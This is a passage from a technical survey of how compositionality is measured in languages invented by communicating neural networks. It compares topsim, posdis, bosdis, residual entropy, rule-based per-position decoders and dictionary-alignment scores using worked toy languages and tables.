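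The weak point is the search for the best division, because with six attributes and 24 positions there are 6²⁴, or nearly 5 × 10¹⁸, ways to assign positions to attributes. Posdis needs no search because it scores each position separately. Bailey and colleagues describe a shortcut that assigns each position to the attribute it shares the most information with, but this doesn't always find the best division.

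Residual entropy can also be misleading when messages are long. *Neural networks can understand compositional functions that humans do not* (2021) computed it for seven artificial languages that described two attributes, each with five values, in ten binary symbols. With the full search, all seven scored 0, the perfect result, including one in which only whole messages had meaning. The paper attributes this to the number of ways to divide a long message, at least one of which probably fits. For example, if 25 objects each get a random string of 30 binary symbols, either half of the string will almost always identify the object. Assigning one half to each attribute then gives a residual entropy of 0, even though the code has no structure. With the shortcut, which searches less thoroughly, the language without meaningful parts scored 0.57 and the compositional one still scored 0, so the shortcut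 was the more useful test in this case.

### Three miniature languages

Chaabouni and colleagues built three small languages to show how posdis, bosdis and topsim differ. Each language uses three-symbol messages to describe 16 objects, which have two attributes with four possible values each. No two objects share a message within a language.

| | Language 1 | Language 2 | Language 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
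| Object (0, 1) | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 5 |
| Object (1, 1) | 0 1 1 | 1 2 1 | 1 5 1 |
| Object (3, 2) | 2 1 2 | 3 2 1 | 3 3 6 |
| Posdis | 1 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Bosdis | 0.42 | 0.13 | 1 |
| Topsim | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In Language 1, the first two symbols encode the first attribute and the third symbol encodes the second attribute. Each position depends on only one attribute, so posdis is 1. Topsim is lower because some changes to the first attribute alter one symbol and others alter two. Chaabouni and colleagues argue that this difference is unrelated to compositionality. Bosdis is low because the symbol 1 can refer to either attribute, depending on its position.

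Language 2 follows a regular pattern except when the first attribute is 3. Its first position always gives the first attribute and scores 1. The second position has 1.55 bits of information about the first attribute, 0.17 about the second and an entropy of 1.92, so it scores (1.55 − 0.17)/1.92, or about 0.71. The third scores 0.67, so the average is 0.79.

Language 3 uses the symbols 0 to 3 only for the first attribute and 4 to 7 only for the second. Every message contains the symbol for the first attribute twice and the symbol for the second once, but the order varies. Someone who knew what the eight symbols meant could read any message. The language's bosdis is 1, but its posdis is only 0.43 because the second and third positions each hold a symbol for the first attribute in some messages and for the second in others.

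Kharitonov and Baroni write that any naïvely compositional language, in which each symbol refers to one element regardless of its neighbours, has the best possible posdis. Language 3 is a counterexample if we treat its symbols as the units of meaning. The claim holds only if a unit is a symbol in a particular position.

Languages 2 and 3 have the same topsim, although one relies on position and the other on the choice of symbols. A researcher can't determine from topsim alone which kind of structure a code has, or where to look for it.

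The scores are also only weakly correlated on the codes that networks invent. Across all the successful runs of Chaabouni and colleagues, the rank correlation was 0.08 between topsim and posdis, 0.31 between posdis and bosdis, and 0.38 between topsim and bosdis. With so many runs even a tiny correlation is statistically significant, so the significance of all three, which they found reassuring, is little evidence of agreement. At 0.08, a language's topsim is almost useless for predicting its posdis. Even 0.38 may overstate the agreement, because both topsim and bosdis fell as the number of available messages grew. Combining runs with small and large vocabularies would therefore make the two scores correlate even if they were unrelated within each setting.

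### One name, two formulas

Papers also use the name posdis for different calculations. Kaszyński (2026), in *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, whose speakers describe physical properties of objects seen on video, attributes the score to Chaabouni and colleagues but divides each gap by the highest mutual information instead of the entropy:

[I(s_j; a₁) − I(s_j; a₂)] / I(s_j; a₁).

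A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The two formulas agree if one attribute determines the symbol, since the highest mutual information then equals the entropy. Otherwise, Kaszyński's version gives a higher score whenever the gap is above zero.

A language that Chaabouni and colleagues analysed in detail shows how much this matters. Its three-symbol messages describe two attributes with 100 values each, and they report a posdis of 0.70. The table gives their information values, which are in nats because they fit natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). They don't list the entropies, but they report that the positions use 91, 96 and 98 different symbols. The fourth column assumes that the symbols in each position are equally common, which gives the highest possible entropies and therefore the lowest possible scores.

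| Position | Information about attribute 1 | Information about attribute 2 | Gap ÷ entropy | Gap ÷ highest information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 2.01 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 4.16 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 4.44 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Average | | | 0.67 | 0.79 |

The reported 0.70 is slightly above 0.67, presumably because some symbols are more common than others. The same language scores 0.79 with Kaszyński's formula. Nearly all the difference comes from the first position, which gives some information about both attributes and mainly helps when the other two positions are ambiguous.

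The two formulas also differ for a second language with the same kind of messages. Its posdis was only 0.05, while Kaszyński's formula gives about 0.11. Its six information values all lie between 1.71 and 2.16 nats, so no position is specific to one attribute. The language is still far from random, since a random code with 100 equally common symbols would have only about 0.57 nats of chance information in each cell. Every position gives a good deal of information about both attributes, yet posdis is near zero, as it would be for a language with no structure.

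The new denominator is most misleading when a position carries almost no information about any attribute. Suppose the symbol in one position has 0.01 bits of information about colour, none about shape, and an entropy of 2.32 bits. The original formula gives 0.01/2.32, or about 0.004. Kaszyński's gives 0.01/0.01 = 1, the same score as a position that identifies the colour perfectly. The new denominator also raises the arbitrary language's score from about 0.07 to about 0.24.

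One argument for the new denominator is that the original formula lowers the score for synonyms. In the background section's example, where x meant red and either y or z meant blue, the symbol had 1 bit of information about the colour and 1.5 bits of entropy, so the original posdis is 0.67, while Kaszyński's is 1. If y and z are just two words for blue, 1 seems the fairer score. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) argues more broadly that topsim, posdis and residual entropy treat some kinds of variation as evidence against compositionality, although human languages are compositional and have plenty of such variation. A perfectly regular language still gets the best possible score on all three, and languages with good scores are very likely to be compositional.

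Neither denominator can always separate useless variation from harmless synonyms. If a paper prints the full table of information values, readers can see which of the two is present and calculate either score. Without the table, scores from the two formulas aren't comparable. For example, Kaszyński reports an average of 0.999 for groups of four speakers. With Kaszyński's formula, this means that each position has almost no information about a second property, but it may still have little information about the first.

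Topsim varies between papers too, because researchers choose their own distances. Kaszyński's objects have ordered values, such as an elasticity of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.9, and the distance between two objects is the total difference in their values. The symbols have no order, so the distance between two messages is the number of positions where they differ. If we treat the values 0 to 4 in the 25-object world as ordered, the topsim of the slot language falls from 1 to 0.61. Changing one attribute still changes one symbol, but the distance between the messages is the same whether the change is small or large. A topsim of 0.6 could therefore come from a perfect slot code in one paper and a rather irregular code in another.

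### A score for each attribute

Posdis gives the repeating language a perfect score because it asks what each position conveys and never asks whether each attribute is conveyed. Denamganaï, Missaoui and Walker (2023), in *Visual Referential Games Further the Emergence of Disentangled Representations*, proposed a second version that starts from the attributes:

speaker-posdis = (1/K) Σ_k [I(s₁; v_k) − I(s₂; v_k)] / H(v_k).

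K is the number of attributes and v_k is the value of attribute k. For each attribute, s₁ and s₂ are now the positions with the most and second-most information about it. This formula is the mutual information gap, an older measure from research on learned representations. Chaabouni and colleagues had derived posdis from it. Denamganaï and colleagues describe the original posdis as reflecting the viewpoint of a listener decoding a message, and their version as reflecting that of a speaker compressing an object into a message.

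Speaker-posdis is meant to reflect both informativeness, which is how much the messages convey about all the attributes, and completeness, which is how well a single position captures each attribute. Suppose the inputs have two attributes, a and b, and a speaker sends a in the first position and always puts the same symbol in the second. Ordinary posdis ignores the second position and gives the code a 1. Speaker-posdis gives 1 for a and 0 for b, so the average is 0.5 because the messages omit b.

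A drawback of requiring completeness is that a language that clearly encodes one attribute twice scores lower than one that encodes it once. The repeating language, for example, scores 0 on speaker-posdis. It gets 0 for b, which it never encodes, and 0 for a, because the two positions are equally informative about a, so the gap is zero.

Speaker-posdis can also be low for a good code. In the easier of two games that Anand and colleagues gave to a pair of language models, objects had four letters with eight possible values each, and messages had twelve binary symbols. In successful runs, the models used three symbols for each letter. If such a code were flawless, every symbol would carry 1 bit of information about its own letter and none about the others, so posdis would be 1. But each letter's 3 bits would be spread evenly over three positions, so the gap between the best and second-best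 position would be zero for every letter, and speaker-posdis would be 0. No code could put a whole letter in one position, because a binary symbol can't distinguish eight values. Speaker-posdis makes sense only when the vocabulary has at least as many symbols as an attribute has values.

Denamganaï and colleagues recommend using the two versions together. In their experiments, speakers chose messages by checking how they themselves would interpret them. Lowering the confidence threshold for this check from 0.98 to 0.85 significantly changed how informative and complete the codes were, but neither accuracy nor the earlier scores could capture the difference. A low speaker-posdis can mean either that an attribute is missing or that several positions share it. Residual entropy separates these cases because it allows several positions to jointly encode one attribute. Accuracy per attribute can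 also help, because it stays at chance for a missing attribute.

### The case for topsim

Bailey and colleagues counted how 35 studies of invented languages assessed compositionality. Most studies used more than one method.

| Method | Studies |
|---|---|
| Topsim | 26 |
| Accuracy on new objects | 26 |
| Inspecting the messages by eye | 20 |
| Any other method, including posdis, bosdis and residual entropy | 12 |

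One recommendation is for the field to settle on the two most common methods, topsim and accuracy on new objects, mainly because the other scores require a known list of attributes. Artificial objects come with such a list, but with photographs nobody can say for certain which concepts the networks should be describing. Topsim needs only a distance between objects, which a researcher can compute from the internal representations of an image-recognition network.

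But that distance may not match what the speaker and listener have learned. Topsim poorly predicted accuracy on new photographs in two studies that measured distance with a separately trained image network. Bailey and colleagues suggest using the speaker's and listener's own representations instead, which would make the test fairer to codes with unfamiliar units. The modular language, for instance, would have a topsim of 1 if its speaker represented objects by the sum and difference of a and b. But a high score would then mean only that the messages match how the networks divide up the world, which need not be by colour and shape.

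They also acknowledge that topsim is too low for languages with synonyms or free word order. For example, "My dog is large" and "He is big, my hound" mean nearly the same thing but share few words. To address this, they propose a family of topsim scores with different distances, such as one that compares the sets of symbols in two messages and ignores their order.

A distance based on sets raises the topsim of the third miniature language from 0.75 to 1. Ignoring repeats, each message in that language contains one symbol for the first attribute and one for the second, so two objects with one attribute in common always share exactly one symbol, and objects with nothing in common share none. The same distance lowers the topsim of the slot language, because it treats 2 3 and 3 2 as identical messages even though their objects have nothing in common. A researcher who tries several distances and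 reports the best result will also find more structure in random codes, so the distance needs to be chosen in advance, or the same search needs to be applied to shuffled messages.

Researchers who know the attributes have less reason to give up the other scores. Bailey and colleagues themselves cite an experiment with hand-made languages in which topsim, posdis and bosdis together could identify the compositional ones, although each had shortcomings alone. Researchers can also use the information table behind posdis to see which position to examine for each attribute, while topsim reduces the whole language to one correlation.

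## Rule-based listeners that infer what each position means

Posdis summarises a table of information values. The table shows where in a message to look for an attribute, such as colour, but not which symbol means red. A per-position decoder, which is a listener without a neural network, uses counts to infer which attribute each position describes and which value each symbol there stands for. If it can identify new objects from their messages, anyone could read the code with a short dictionary.

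The idea predates research on invented languages. Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, studied rules that classify an example by a single feature. On most of the datasets, the best such rule was as accurate as those that most machine-learning systems produced. A per-position decoder uses the same kind of rule to predict an attribute value from the symbol at one position.

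### How the decoder works

The decoder needs a list of objects with known attributes, together with the speaker's message for each. The procedure has six steps:

1. Set aside some of the objects for testing.
2. For the remaining objects, count how often each symbol at each position occurs with each value of each attribute.
3. From these counts, compute the mutual information between every position and every attribute. Assign each position to the attribute with which it shares the most.
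4. Map each symbol at a position to the value of that attribute it most often occurs with.
5. Decode the test messages by looking up their symbols.
6. Compute the share of correct values for each attribute, and the share of objects with every value correct.

Suppose the test object is (2, 3), whose message in the slot language is 2 3. In the messages for the other 24 objects, the symbol 2 occurs four times in the first position, always with a = 2, and the symbol 3 occurs four times in the second position, always with b = 3. The decoder therefore answers (2, 3), although it has never seen this message.

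Codes from trained networks are messier, so the decoder needs rules for ties and missing evidence. If several values are equally common for a symbol, the decoder should pick one of them at random, because always picking the first would make the score depend on how the researcher numbered the values. If a test message contains a symbol that never occurred at that position before, or if no position was assigned to an attribute, the decoder has no evidence and should choose at random from all the attribute's values, with equal probability.

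The decoder may also assign two positions to the same attribute. If it used only the more informative one, it would fail whenever a value takes two symbols to express. It can instead add the counts, scoring each value by the number of times it occurred with the first symbol plus the number of times it occurred with the second. Counting pairs of symbols would capture more, but 100 symbols make 10,000 pairs, most of which would occur too rarely to be informative.

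The decoder needs to add counts across positions to interpret the first of Chaabouni and colleagues' three miniature languages. The first two positions encode values 0, 1, 2 and 3 of one attribute as 0 0, 0 1, 2 0 and 2 1, so either symbol alone leaves two values possible. In a message that starts with 0 0, the first symbol has occurred four times with value 0 and four times with value 1. The second has occurred four times with value 0 and four times with value 2. Value 0 therefore scores 8, while values 1 and 2 score 4 each, so the decoder correctly chooses value 0.

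### Results on the four example languages

The table gives the decoder's accuracy in percent. In the "same objects" columns, the decoder names the 25 objects from which it took its counts. In the "new objects" columns, it names each object using counts from only the other 24 (leave-one-out). In the modular and arbitrary languages, mutual information gives little reason to prefer either assignment, so the first position is assigned to a and the second to b. The arbitrary language's figures are averages over random pairings, and those for whole objects are approximate.

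| Language | a, same objects | b, same objects | Whole, same objects | a, new objects | b, new objects | Whole, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Modular | 20 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeating | 100 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Arbitrary | 43 | 43 | 18 | 15 | 15 | 2 |
| Blind guessing | 20 | 20 | 4 | 20 | 20 | 4 |

As expected, the decoder recovers everything in the slot language, while in the repeating language it recovers *a* perfectly and guesses *b*. The other two languages show how the choice of test objects can distort the score.

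### Good scores on a random code

The arbitrary language has no rules to find, yet the decoder names 43 percent of its values correctly on the objects it has counted, more than twice the chance rate. Each symbol occurs in the first position for five objects, which are a random draw from the 25. Some value of a nearly always repeats among the five, and the most common value occurs 2.14 times on average. The decoder gets exactly those objects right, so its accuracy is 2.14/5, or 43 percent. If the decoder may also choose the best-fitting assignment of positions, its score rises slightly.

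A larger vocabulary makes this worse. If a speaker described the same 25 objects with random symbols from a vocabulary of 100, most symbols used at a given position would occur there only once. The decoder would assign each of these symbols whatever value its one object had. It would name about 91 percent of values correctly on those objects and do no better than chance on new ones. Kutztown University's *Rudimentary Rules*, a lecture on single-feature classifiers, gives ID numbers as the standard example of this mistake, since a rule based on them makes no errors on known cases but is useless for new ones.

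*Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026) demonstrates the same effect with messages about rules instead of objects. The speaker sees a few worked examples of a transformation of a coloured grid and sends eight symbols. A second network, the executor, has to apply the transformation to a new grid. To test how well the rules could be identified from the messages, Capone fitted simple decoders on half of the episodes and scored them on the other half. For comparison, Capone also generated independent random messages for 239 families of rules. On these, the decoders identified the family 0.3 percent of the time, where chance was 0.4 percent. But the normalised mutual information between the same messages and their families, calculated without holding any messages out, was 1, its maximum.

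### Why leave-one-out gives zero on the modular language

Holding out objects prevents this kind of inflation, but it can push scores below chance. On the modular language, random guessing would score 20 percent per attribute, but the decoder gets every value wrong.

The object (2, 3), for example, has the message 4 0. Five objects have 4 as their first symbol: (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 0). Each value of a occurs exactly once among them. When the researcher leaves out (2, 3), the decoder's remaining examples pair the symbol 4 with a = 0, 1, 3 and 4, once each. These four values tie for the most common, and the correct value, 2, is not among them, so the decoder will be wrong however it breaks the tie.

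The same happens with b. Five objects have 0 as their second symbol, each with a different value of b, and leaving out (2, 3) removes the only one with b = 3. This is true of every object in the language, because no two objects share both a first symbol and a value of a, or both a second symbol and a value of b.

Larger test sets don't solve the problem. Each test object is the only object that pairs its symbol with the correct value, so the decoder never sees that pairing among the remaining objects. It can be right only by guessing, which it does when the symbol appears in none of their messages.

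A decoder that chose the *least* common value would get every object right because the missing object leaves a gap in the counts, even though the decoder had not learned the rule. Still, a score of exactly zero on both attributes suggests that the code is unusually regular, with symbols spread perfectly evenly over the values, since random pairings average 15 percent.

Statisticians have long known about the underlying problem. *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection* (Kohavi, 1995) illustrates it with measurements of 150 irises, 50 from each of three species. A rule that always predicts the most common species should be right a third of the time. With leave-one-out it is never right, because removing a flower leaves 49 of its own species and 50 of each of the others, so the rule predicts one of the other species. When Kohavi instead set aside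 a third of the flowers at random, the average accuracy was 21.7 percent, still well below a third.

This is why the decoder should guess evenly among an attribute's values when no position describes that attribute. In the repeating language, no position describes b. If the decoder guessed the most common value of b, it would score 0 percent instead of 20, for the same reason as Kohavi's rule.

Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, show that the problem also affects ordinary learning algorithms. When they trained logistic regression models on random data with two classes, leave-one-out gave an average score of 0.23 on their measure, where a fair test would give 0.5. Each time they hold out an example, their fix is to also remove one of the opposite class from the training data, which keeps the balance between the classes constant.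 Applying the same fix to the modular language would remove one object for each of the four wrong values that occur with the symbol. No object with that symbol would then remain, so the decoder would guess and score 20 percent.

A more general safeguard is to compare the score with that of shuffled messages, as for posdis, provided that each shuffle repeats the whole procedure, including the assignment of positions. For the 25 objects here, shuffled messages score about 15 percent per attribute with leave-one-out and a fixed assignment. An accuracy of 20 percent would therefore be slightly above the shuffled baseline, although it equals the rate for blind guessing. Capone used a similar control, shuffling the family labels 200 times in the half of the data used for fitting.

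### Cue validity

A decoder that reads one symbol can only be as good as that symbol allows. Chaabouni and colleagues call this limit cue validity. For the symbol s_p at position p and an attribute a, it is

CV(s_p, a) = max_v P(v | s_p),

the probability of the most likely value v of the attribute once the symbol is known. If a symbol occurs with red objects 80 percent of the time, its cue validity for colour is 0.8. Always answering "red" is then the best possible strategy for a listener that sees only this symbol, however sophisticated the listener may be.

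Averaged over all messages, a position's cue validity for an attribute equals the accuracy of a decoder that reads only that position and is built from counts of the same messages. In the slot language, the first position has an average cue validity of 1 for a and 0.2 for b. In the modular language, every symbol has a cue validity of 0.2 for both attributes, so no listener can beat chance by reading one symbol.

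The limit lets researchers estimate how well the decoder would perform on a language from trained networks, even if nobody has run it on that language. In Chaabouni and colleagues' language with a posdis of 0.70, the third position mainly describes the first attribute, which has 100 values. When they shuffled the symbols in the other two positions among the messages, the neural listener still named 89 percent of the first attribute's values correctly. Only the third position still held useful information, so its average cue validity must be at least 0.89. By the same reasoning, the second position's cue validity for the second attribute is at least 0.68.

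On messages it had already counted, a decoder that read one position per attribute would get between 89 and about 98 percent of the first attribute's values right, and between 68 and about 95 percent of the second's. The upper limits come from applying Fano's inequality to the information values. The neural listener got more than 99 percent of whole objects right, possibly with help from the first position. Chaabouni and colleagues found that the first symbol had a higher cue validity for an attribute in exactly those messages where that attribute's main symbol had low cue validity.

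### How the decoder relates to posdis

Posdis and the decoder use the same counts. Posdis is high when each position describes only one attribute, whereas the decoder scores well when it can recover every attribute from some position, whatever else that position conveys.

The repeating language has a perfect posdis, but the decoder gets only one whole object in five right, because the messages omit b. Posdis can also fall while the decoder stays perfect. Suppose a speaker of the slot language starts using two symbols for each value of a, one for objects with an even b and one for objects with an odd b. The first position now gives 2.32 bits about a and 0.97 bits about b, and its entropy is 3.29 bits. Its posdis score falls from 1 to 0.41, and the average over both positions falls to 0.71. The decoder still gets every object right, even with leave-one-out, because each symbol in the first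 position always occurs with the same value of a, so the decoder treats the two symbols for that value as synonyms.

Extra positions also lower posdis without affecting the decoder. If the slot language had a third symbol encoding (a + b) modulo 5, that position would score 0 and posdis would be 0.67, but the decoder would still decode the first two positions perfectly.

The two tests agree when posdis is exactly 1, no two objects share a message, and the objects include every combination of values. The positions that describe an attribute are then enough to identify its value, so only the correct value has occurred with every symbol the message has in those positions. Adding the counts therefore always gives the correct value the highest score, at least on the objects the decoder has counted.

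### The gap between the decoder and the neural listener

Most researchers will already know the neural listener's accuracy, so they can compare it with the rule-based decoder's. The comparison should use the same messages and task for both, so if the neural listener names attribute values, the decoder must name them too. In a referential game, the decoder can pick the candidate that matches the most decoded values. The test objects should be new to both, because a neural listener can memorise any code for its training objects.

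If the decoder and the neural listener are both accurate and the gap between them is small, simple slot rules are enough to read the code. This doesn't prove that the neural listener follows those rules, since it could reach the same answers in another way. A small gap at low accuracy can mean that the messages lack information needed to identify the objects. In the repeating language, for example, the decoder and the best possible neural listener both name only 20 percent of whole objects correctly for this reason.

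If the neural listener is much more accurate than the decoder, it must be using information that the decoder ignores, such as combinations of symbols. Chaabouni and colleagues' second example has a posdis of only 0.05, but its listener was right about more than 99 percent of new objects. The decoder would assign only the first position to the second attribute, based on mutual information. Fano's inequality limits the decoder's accuracy on that attribute to about 57 percent, even for messages it has counted, so the listener is at least 42 percentage points more accurate.

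A large gap doesn't show that the code lacks rules. A neural listener can learn to read both the modular and the arbitrary language perfectly on training objects, while the decoder fails on both. One has a rule that takes a single line, and the other has none. An example from Kuciński, Kołodziej and colleagues (2021), in *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases In The Emergence*, shows how little it takes to create such a gap. They start with a compositional code for red and green squares and circles, and swap the messages of the two circles:

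| Object | Original message | Message after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | a a | a a |
| Green square | a b | a b |
| Red circle | b a | b b |
| Green circle | b b | b a |

The first symbol still gives the shape. But after the swap, an *a* in second position means red for squares and green for circles, so a decoder that reads only that symbol has to guess the colour. A listener that also reads the first symbol gets the colour right every time.

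Kuciński and colleagues point out that the new code is still compositional for a different pair of features, shape and a feature that groups red squares with green circles. Similarly, the decoder would score 100 percent on the modular language if the researcher described the objects by a − b and a + b, modulo 5. A researcher who tries several descriptions must run the same search on shuffled messages, as with the choice of distances for topsim.

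The decoder also depends on the researcher's list of attributes in a more basic way, because a neural listener may succeed without using any of them. *Compositional properties of emergent languages in deep learning* (2020) describes networks that reached about 90 percent accuracy in a referential game with images of characters. A classifier trained on their messages could not recover which characters the images showed, and the paper concludes that the networks were communicating about lower-level visual properties. The classifier failed because the researchers were looking for the wrong content, so a better way of combining symbols might not have helped.

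People can also miss structure. In *Emergence of Numeric Concepts in Multi-Agent Autonomous Communication* (2019), the researchers saw no significant pattern in an invented code, but newly initialised neural listeners learned it and could interpret messages about sets of objects that had not appeared in their training.

### Hand-written speakers

A code can also be easy for the decoder to interpret but hard for a neural listener. Researchers can test for this by replacing the neural speaker with a fixed rule. *Meta-Referential Games to Learn Compositional Learning Behaviours* (Denamganaï, Missaoui and Walker, 2022) does this in an unusually demanding game.

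Each episode of the game creates a new world with three attributes, each with two to five values, and gives the symbols new meanings. The listener first sees examples that cover every value, then has to interpret messages about new combinations. Its weights stay fixed during the episode, so it has to learn the code by remembering the examples. The hand-written speaker sends one symbol per attribute, in a fixed order, followed by an end symbol. For example, before the symbols are given new meanings, the values 0, 1, 2 become the message 1 2 3 0, where 0 marks the end.

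This code has a posdis of 0.92 and a topsim of 0.97. Its bosdis is only 0.12 because the speaker uses the same symbols for different attributes, as in the slot language. A per-position decoder given the values in each example could decode it easily. The neural listeners were correct on new combinations only 60 to 75 percent of the time, where chance was 50 percent.

The listeners never saw the attribute values themselves. They saw a number between −1 and 1 for each attribute and had to work out from several examples how many values the attribute had and where one ended and the next began. They could therefore fail even if they understood the messages, so their poor results don't show that slot rules are hard for neural networks to learn. With one sample of each object, accuracy rose from 62 to 75 percent as the minimum number of examples per value went from one to four. With several different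 samples of each object, more examples didn't improve accuracy.

A hand-written speaker still helps identify which network is responsible for a failure. When Denamganaï and colleagues trained both networks from scratch, accuracy was only 52 to 54 percent, and the invented codes had an average posdis between 0.14 and 0.24. Replacing the trained speaker with the hand-written one raised accuracy by roughly 10 to 20 points in most settings. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in inventing a usable code, but a large part remained even with an ideal code.

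*Emergent Communication of Generalizations* (2021) uses ready-made descriptions for a similar purpose, to estimate the best score a listener could reach. In a world of simple shapes, listeners given correct descriptions of the concepts were almost perfect, so the listener's design didn't limit the invented codes' scores. With photographs of birds, human captions gave about the same accuracy as the invented code, 79 percent for familiar classes and 71 percent for new ones. The invented code's score looks much better next to that result than next to a theoretical maximum of 100 percent.

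### What researchers report

There is no standard way to report a rule-based listener's accuracy beside a neural one's. The closest established score is conflict count, which Kuciński and colleagues report together with the neural listener's accuracy. Like the decoder, it finds the most common value for each symbol at each position, then counts how often the symbol occurs with any other value. The score is the lowest total across all ways of giving each attribute its own position. A score of 0 means every symbol has a single meaning.

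The four example languages each contain 50 symbols in total, two for each of the 25 objects. The slot language has 0 conflicts, the repeating language 20, the modular language 40 and the arbitrary language about 28. Conflict count is the number of errors the decoder makes on messages it has already counted. It has the same weakness as any score without held-out objects, since a random code with a large vocabulary would have few conflicts.

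*Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of the field, lists tolerance of redundancy as an advantage of conflict count, but notes that the score assumes messages with exactly as many symbols as there are attributes. In *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020) compared seven scores on hand-made codes and had to leave conflict count undefined for two of the codes. The decoder does not need equal numbers of symbols and attributes, because it can assign several positions to one attribute and ignore uninformative positions.

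Capone goes further by using separate data for fitting and scoring and comparing the results with the neural executor's success. Its decoders treat each message as a whole. One looks for an identical message in the fitted half and gives the rule family that most often had it. The other finds the message that differs in the fewest positions. With 239 families, both decoders scored 9 percent on codes that the networks had learned from reward alone. When the speaker learned from gradients of the executor's errors instead, exact matching scored 22 percent and nearest matching scored 42 percent. This suggests that the speaker gave each family a group of similar messages instead of one fixed label.

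Such decoders can't replace per-position decoders because they can't combine information about separate parts. When one object is left out of the slot language, no message identical to its own remains, and the eight most similar messages all belong to objects that share only one value with it. The second decoder would name each attribute correctly half the time and never get the whole object right.

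Capone's comparison also can't be expressed as a gap in percentage points, because choosing one of 100 known rules is easier than carrying one out. For new three-step transformations, the decoders identified the rule from gradient-trained messages 47 to 56 percent of the time, while the executor produced the correct grid 19 percent of the time. Across 50 reward-trained runs, however, the executor's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.92 with how often the rule could be identified from the messages.

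## Decoders that find words and meanings without fixed positions

A per-position decoder relies on each attribute having its own place in the message, but some networks don't use order. The speaker in *CtD* picks the symbols from a learned vocabulary that best fit an object and sends them as an unordered collection. In one test, the objects had five attributes with ten values each, and the vocabulary had 50 symbols. The listener was always right, and each symbol stood for exactly one value, but posdis was 0.05 because a value's symbol had no fixed position.

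Other methods can read such codes. They start from a list of messages, each paired with the set of concepts it should convey, such as "red" and "circle". They differ in what they treat as a word and in how many meanings a word may have.

### Aligning symbols with concepts

Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018), in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, introduced context independence, a score that is high when each concept has its own symbol and that symbol has no other meaning. In their game, only the speaker sees the goal. The listener moves around a grid of 25 squares to collect a certain number of blocks of a certain colour. In harder versions, it must also paint or deliver them.

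The score relies on IBM Model 1, an old machine-translation algorithm that learns a dictionary from pairs of sentences without knowing which word translates which. Suppose the message 7 6 means "one yellow" and 7 0 means "two yellow". The algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. It divides the credit for each symbol equally among the concepts in its task. Half of the credit that "yellow" receives comes from 7, and a quarter each from 6 and 0. For "one", half comes from 7 and half from 6.
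2. It divides the credit again, in proportion to these shares. The share of 6 is ½ for "one" but only ¼ for "yellow", so "one" now gets two thirds of the credit for 6.
3. It repeats this until the shares settle, with 7 meaning "yellow", 6 "one" and 0 "two".

Bogin and colleagues run the algorithm in both directions on 1,000 rounds of the game. This gives p(v | c), the probability of symbol v given concept c, and p(c | v), the reverse. For each concept c, let v_c be the symbol with the highest p(c | v). The score is then

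CI = (1/|C|) Σ_c p(v_c | c) · p(c | v_c),

where |C| is the number of concepts. A perfect dictionary scores 1. If a concept has two equally common synonyms, its contribution falls to 0.5.

When the task was only to collect blocks, random messages scored between 0.01 and 0.03. A fixed random message for each task scored 0.09 to 0.17, although listeners could learn such a code and complete nearly all the tasks. Speakers trained with Bogin and colleagues' method scored 0.29 to 0.62. These averages can be compared only between games of the same size, because the score also depends on the number of symbols and concepts.

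One of the invented codes scored 0.74. The table shows its most common message for each task.

| | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 7 6 | 7 0 | 7 3 |
| Red | 2 6 | 2 0 | 2 3 |
| Maroon | 4 6 | 4 0 | 4 3 |
| Grey | 5 6 | 5 0 | 1 |
| Blue | 8 6 | 8 | 9 |

Most of this code works like a dictionary. The exceptions are "two blue", which leaves out the symbol for "two", and "three grey" and "three blue", which each have their own symbol.

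### Matching each symbol to one concept

Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir (2024), in *Concept-Best-Matching*, replace these probabilities with a one-to-one assignment of symbols to concepts. For each symbol and concept, they count the messages that contain the symbol and convey the concept. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the assignment with the highest total count. To get a score between 0 and 1, they take the number of symbols or concepts in each message, whichever is larger, add these numbers across all messages, and divide the total count by this sum.

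The code above is small enough to match by hand, counting each of its 15 messages once:

| Concept | Yellow | Red | Maroon | Grey | Blue | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched symbol | 7 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Messages with both | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The total is 25. Every task has two concepts and no message has more than two symbols, so the maximum is 15 × 2 = 30. The score is therefore 25/30, or 0.83. The symbols 1 and 9 are left over. Carmeli and colleagues call such symbols paraphrases, but here each one stands for a combination of two concepts.

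This matching is easy because each concept's most common symbol is different. When two concepts have the same most common symbol, matching the pair with the largest count first can give a lower total. Suppose x occurs six times with "red" and five times with "circle", while y occurs four times with "red" and never with "circle". Matching x to "red" leaves only "circle" for y, for a total of 6 + 0 = 6. Matching x to "circle" and y to "red" gives 5 + 4 = 9.

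The next table shows both scores for three of the example languages and for a version of the slot language that uses the symbols 5 to 9 in the second position.

| Language | Context independence | Concept-best-matching |
|---|---|---|
| Slot | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slot, separate symbols | 1 | 1 |
| Modular | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Repeating | 0.26 | 0.5 |

The slot language loses half its score because both methods, like bosdis, ignore the position that distinguishes a symbol's two uses. The repeating language gets the same matching score, but because its messages don't convey b. A per-position decoder easily distinguishes the two languages.

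The arbitrary language gets a matching score of about 0.3, higher than the modular language, because the algorithm picks out the most favourable coincidences. Carmeli and colleagues also found that scores were higher on smaller samples and became stable above about 500 messages.

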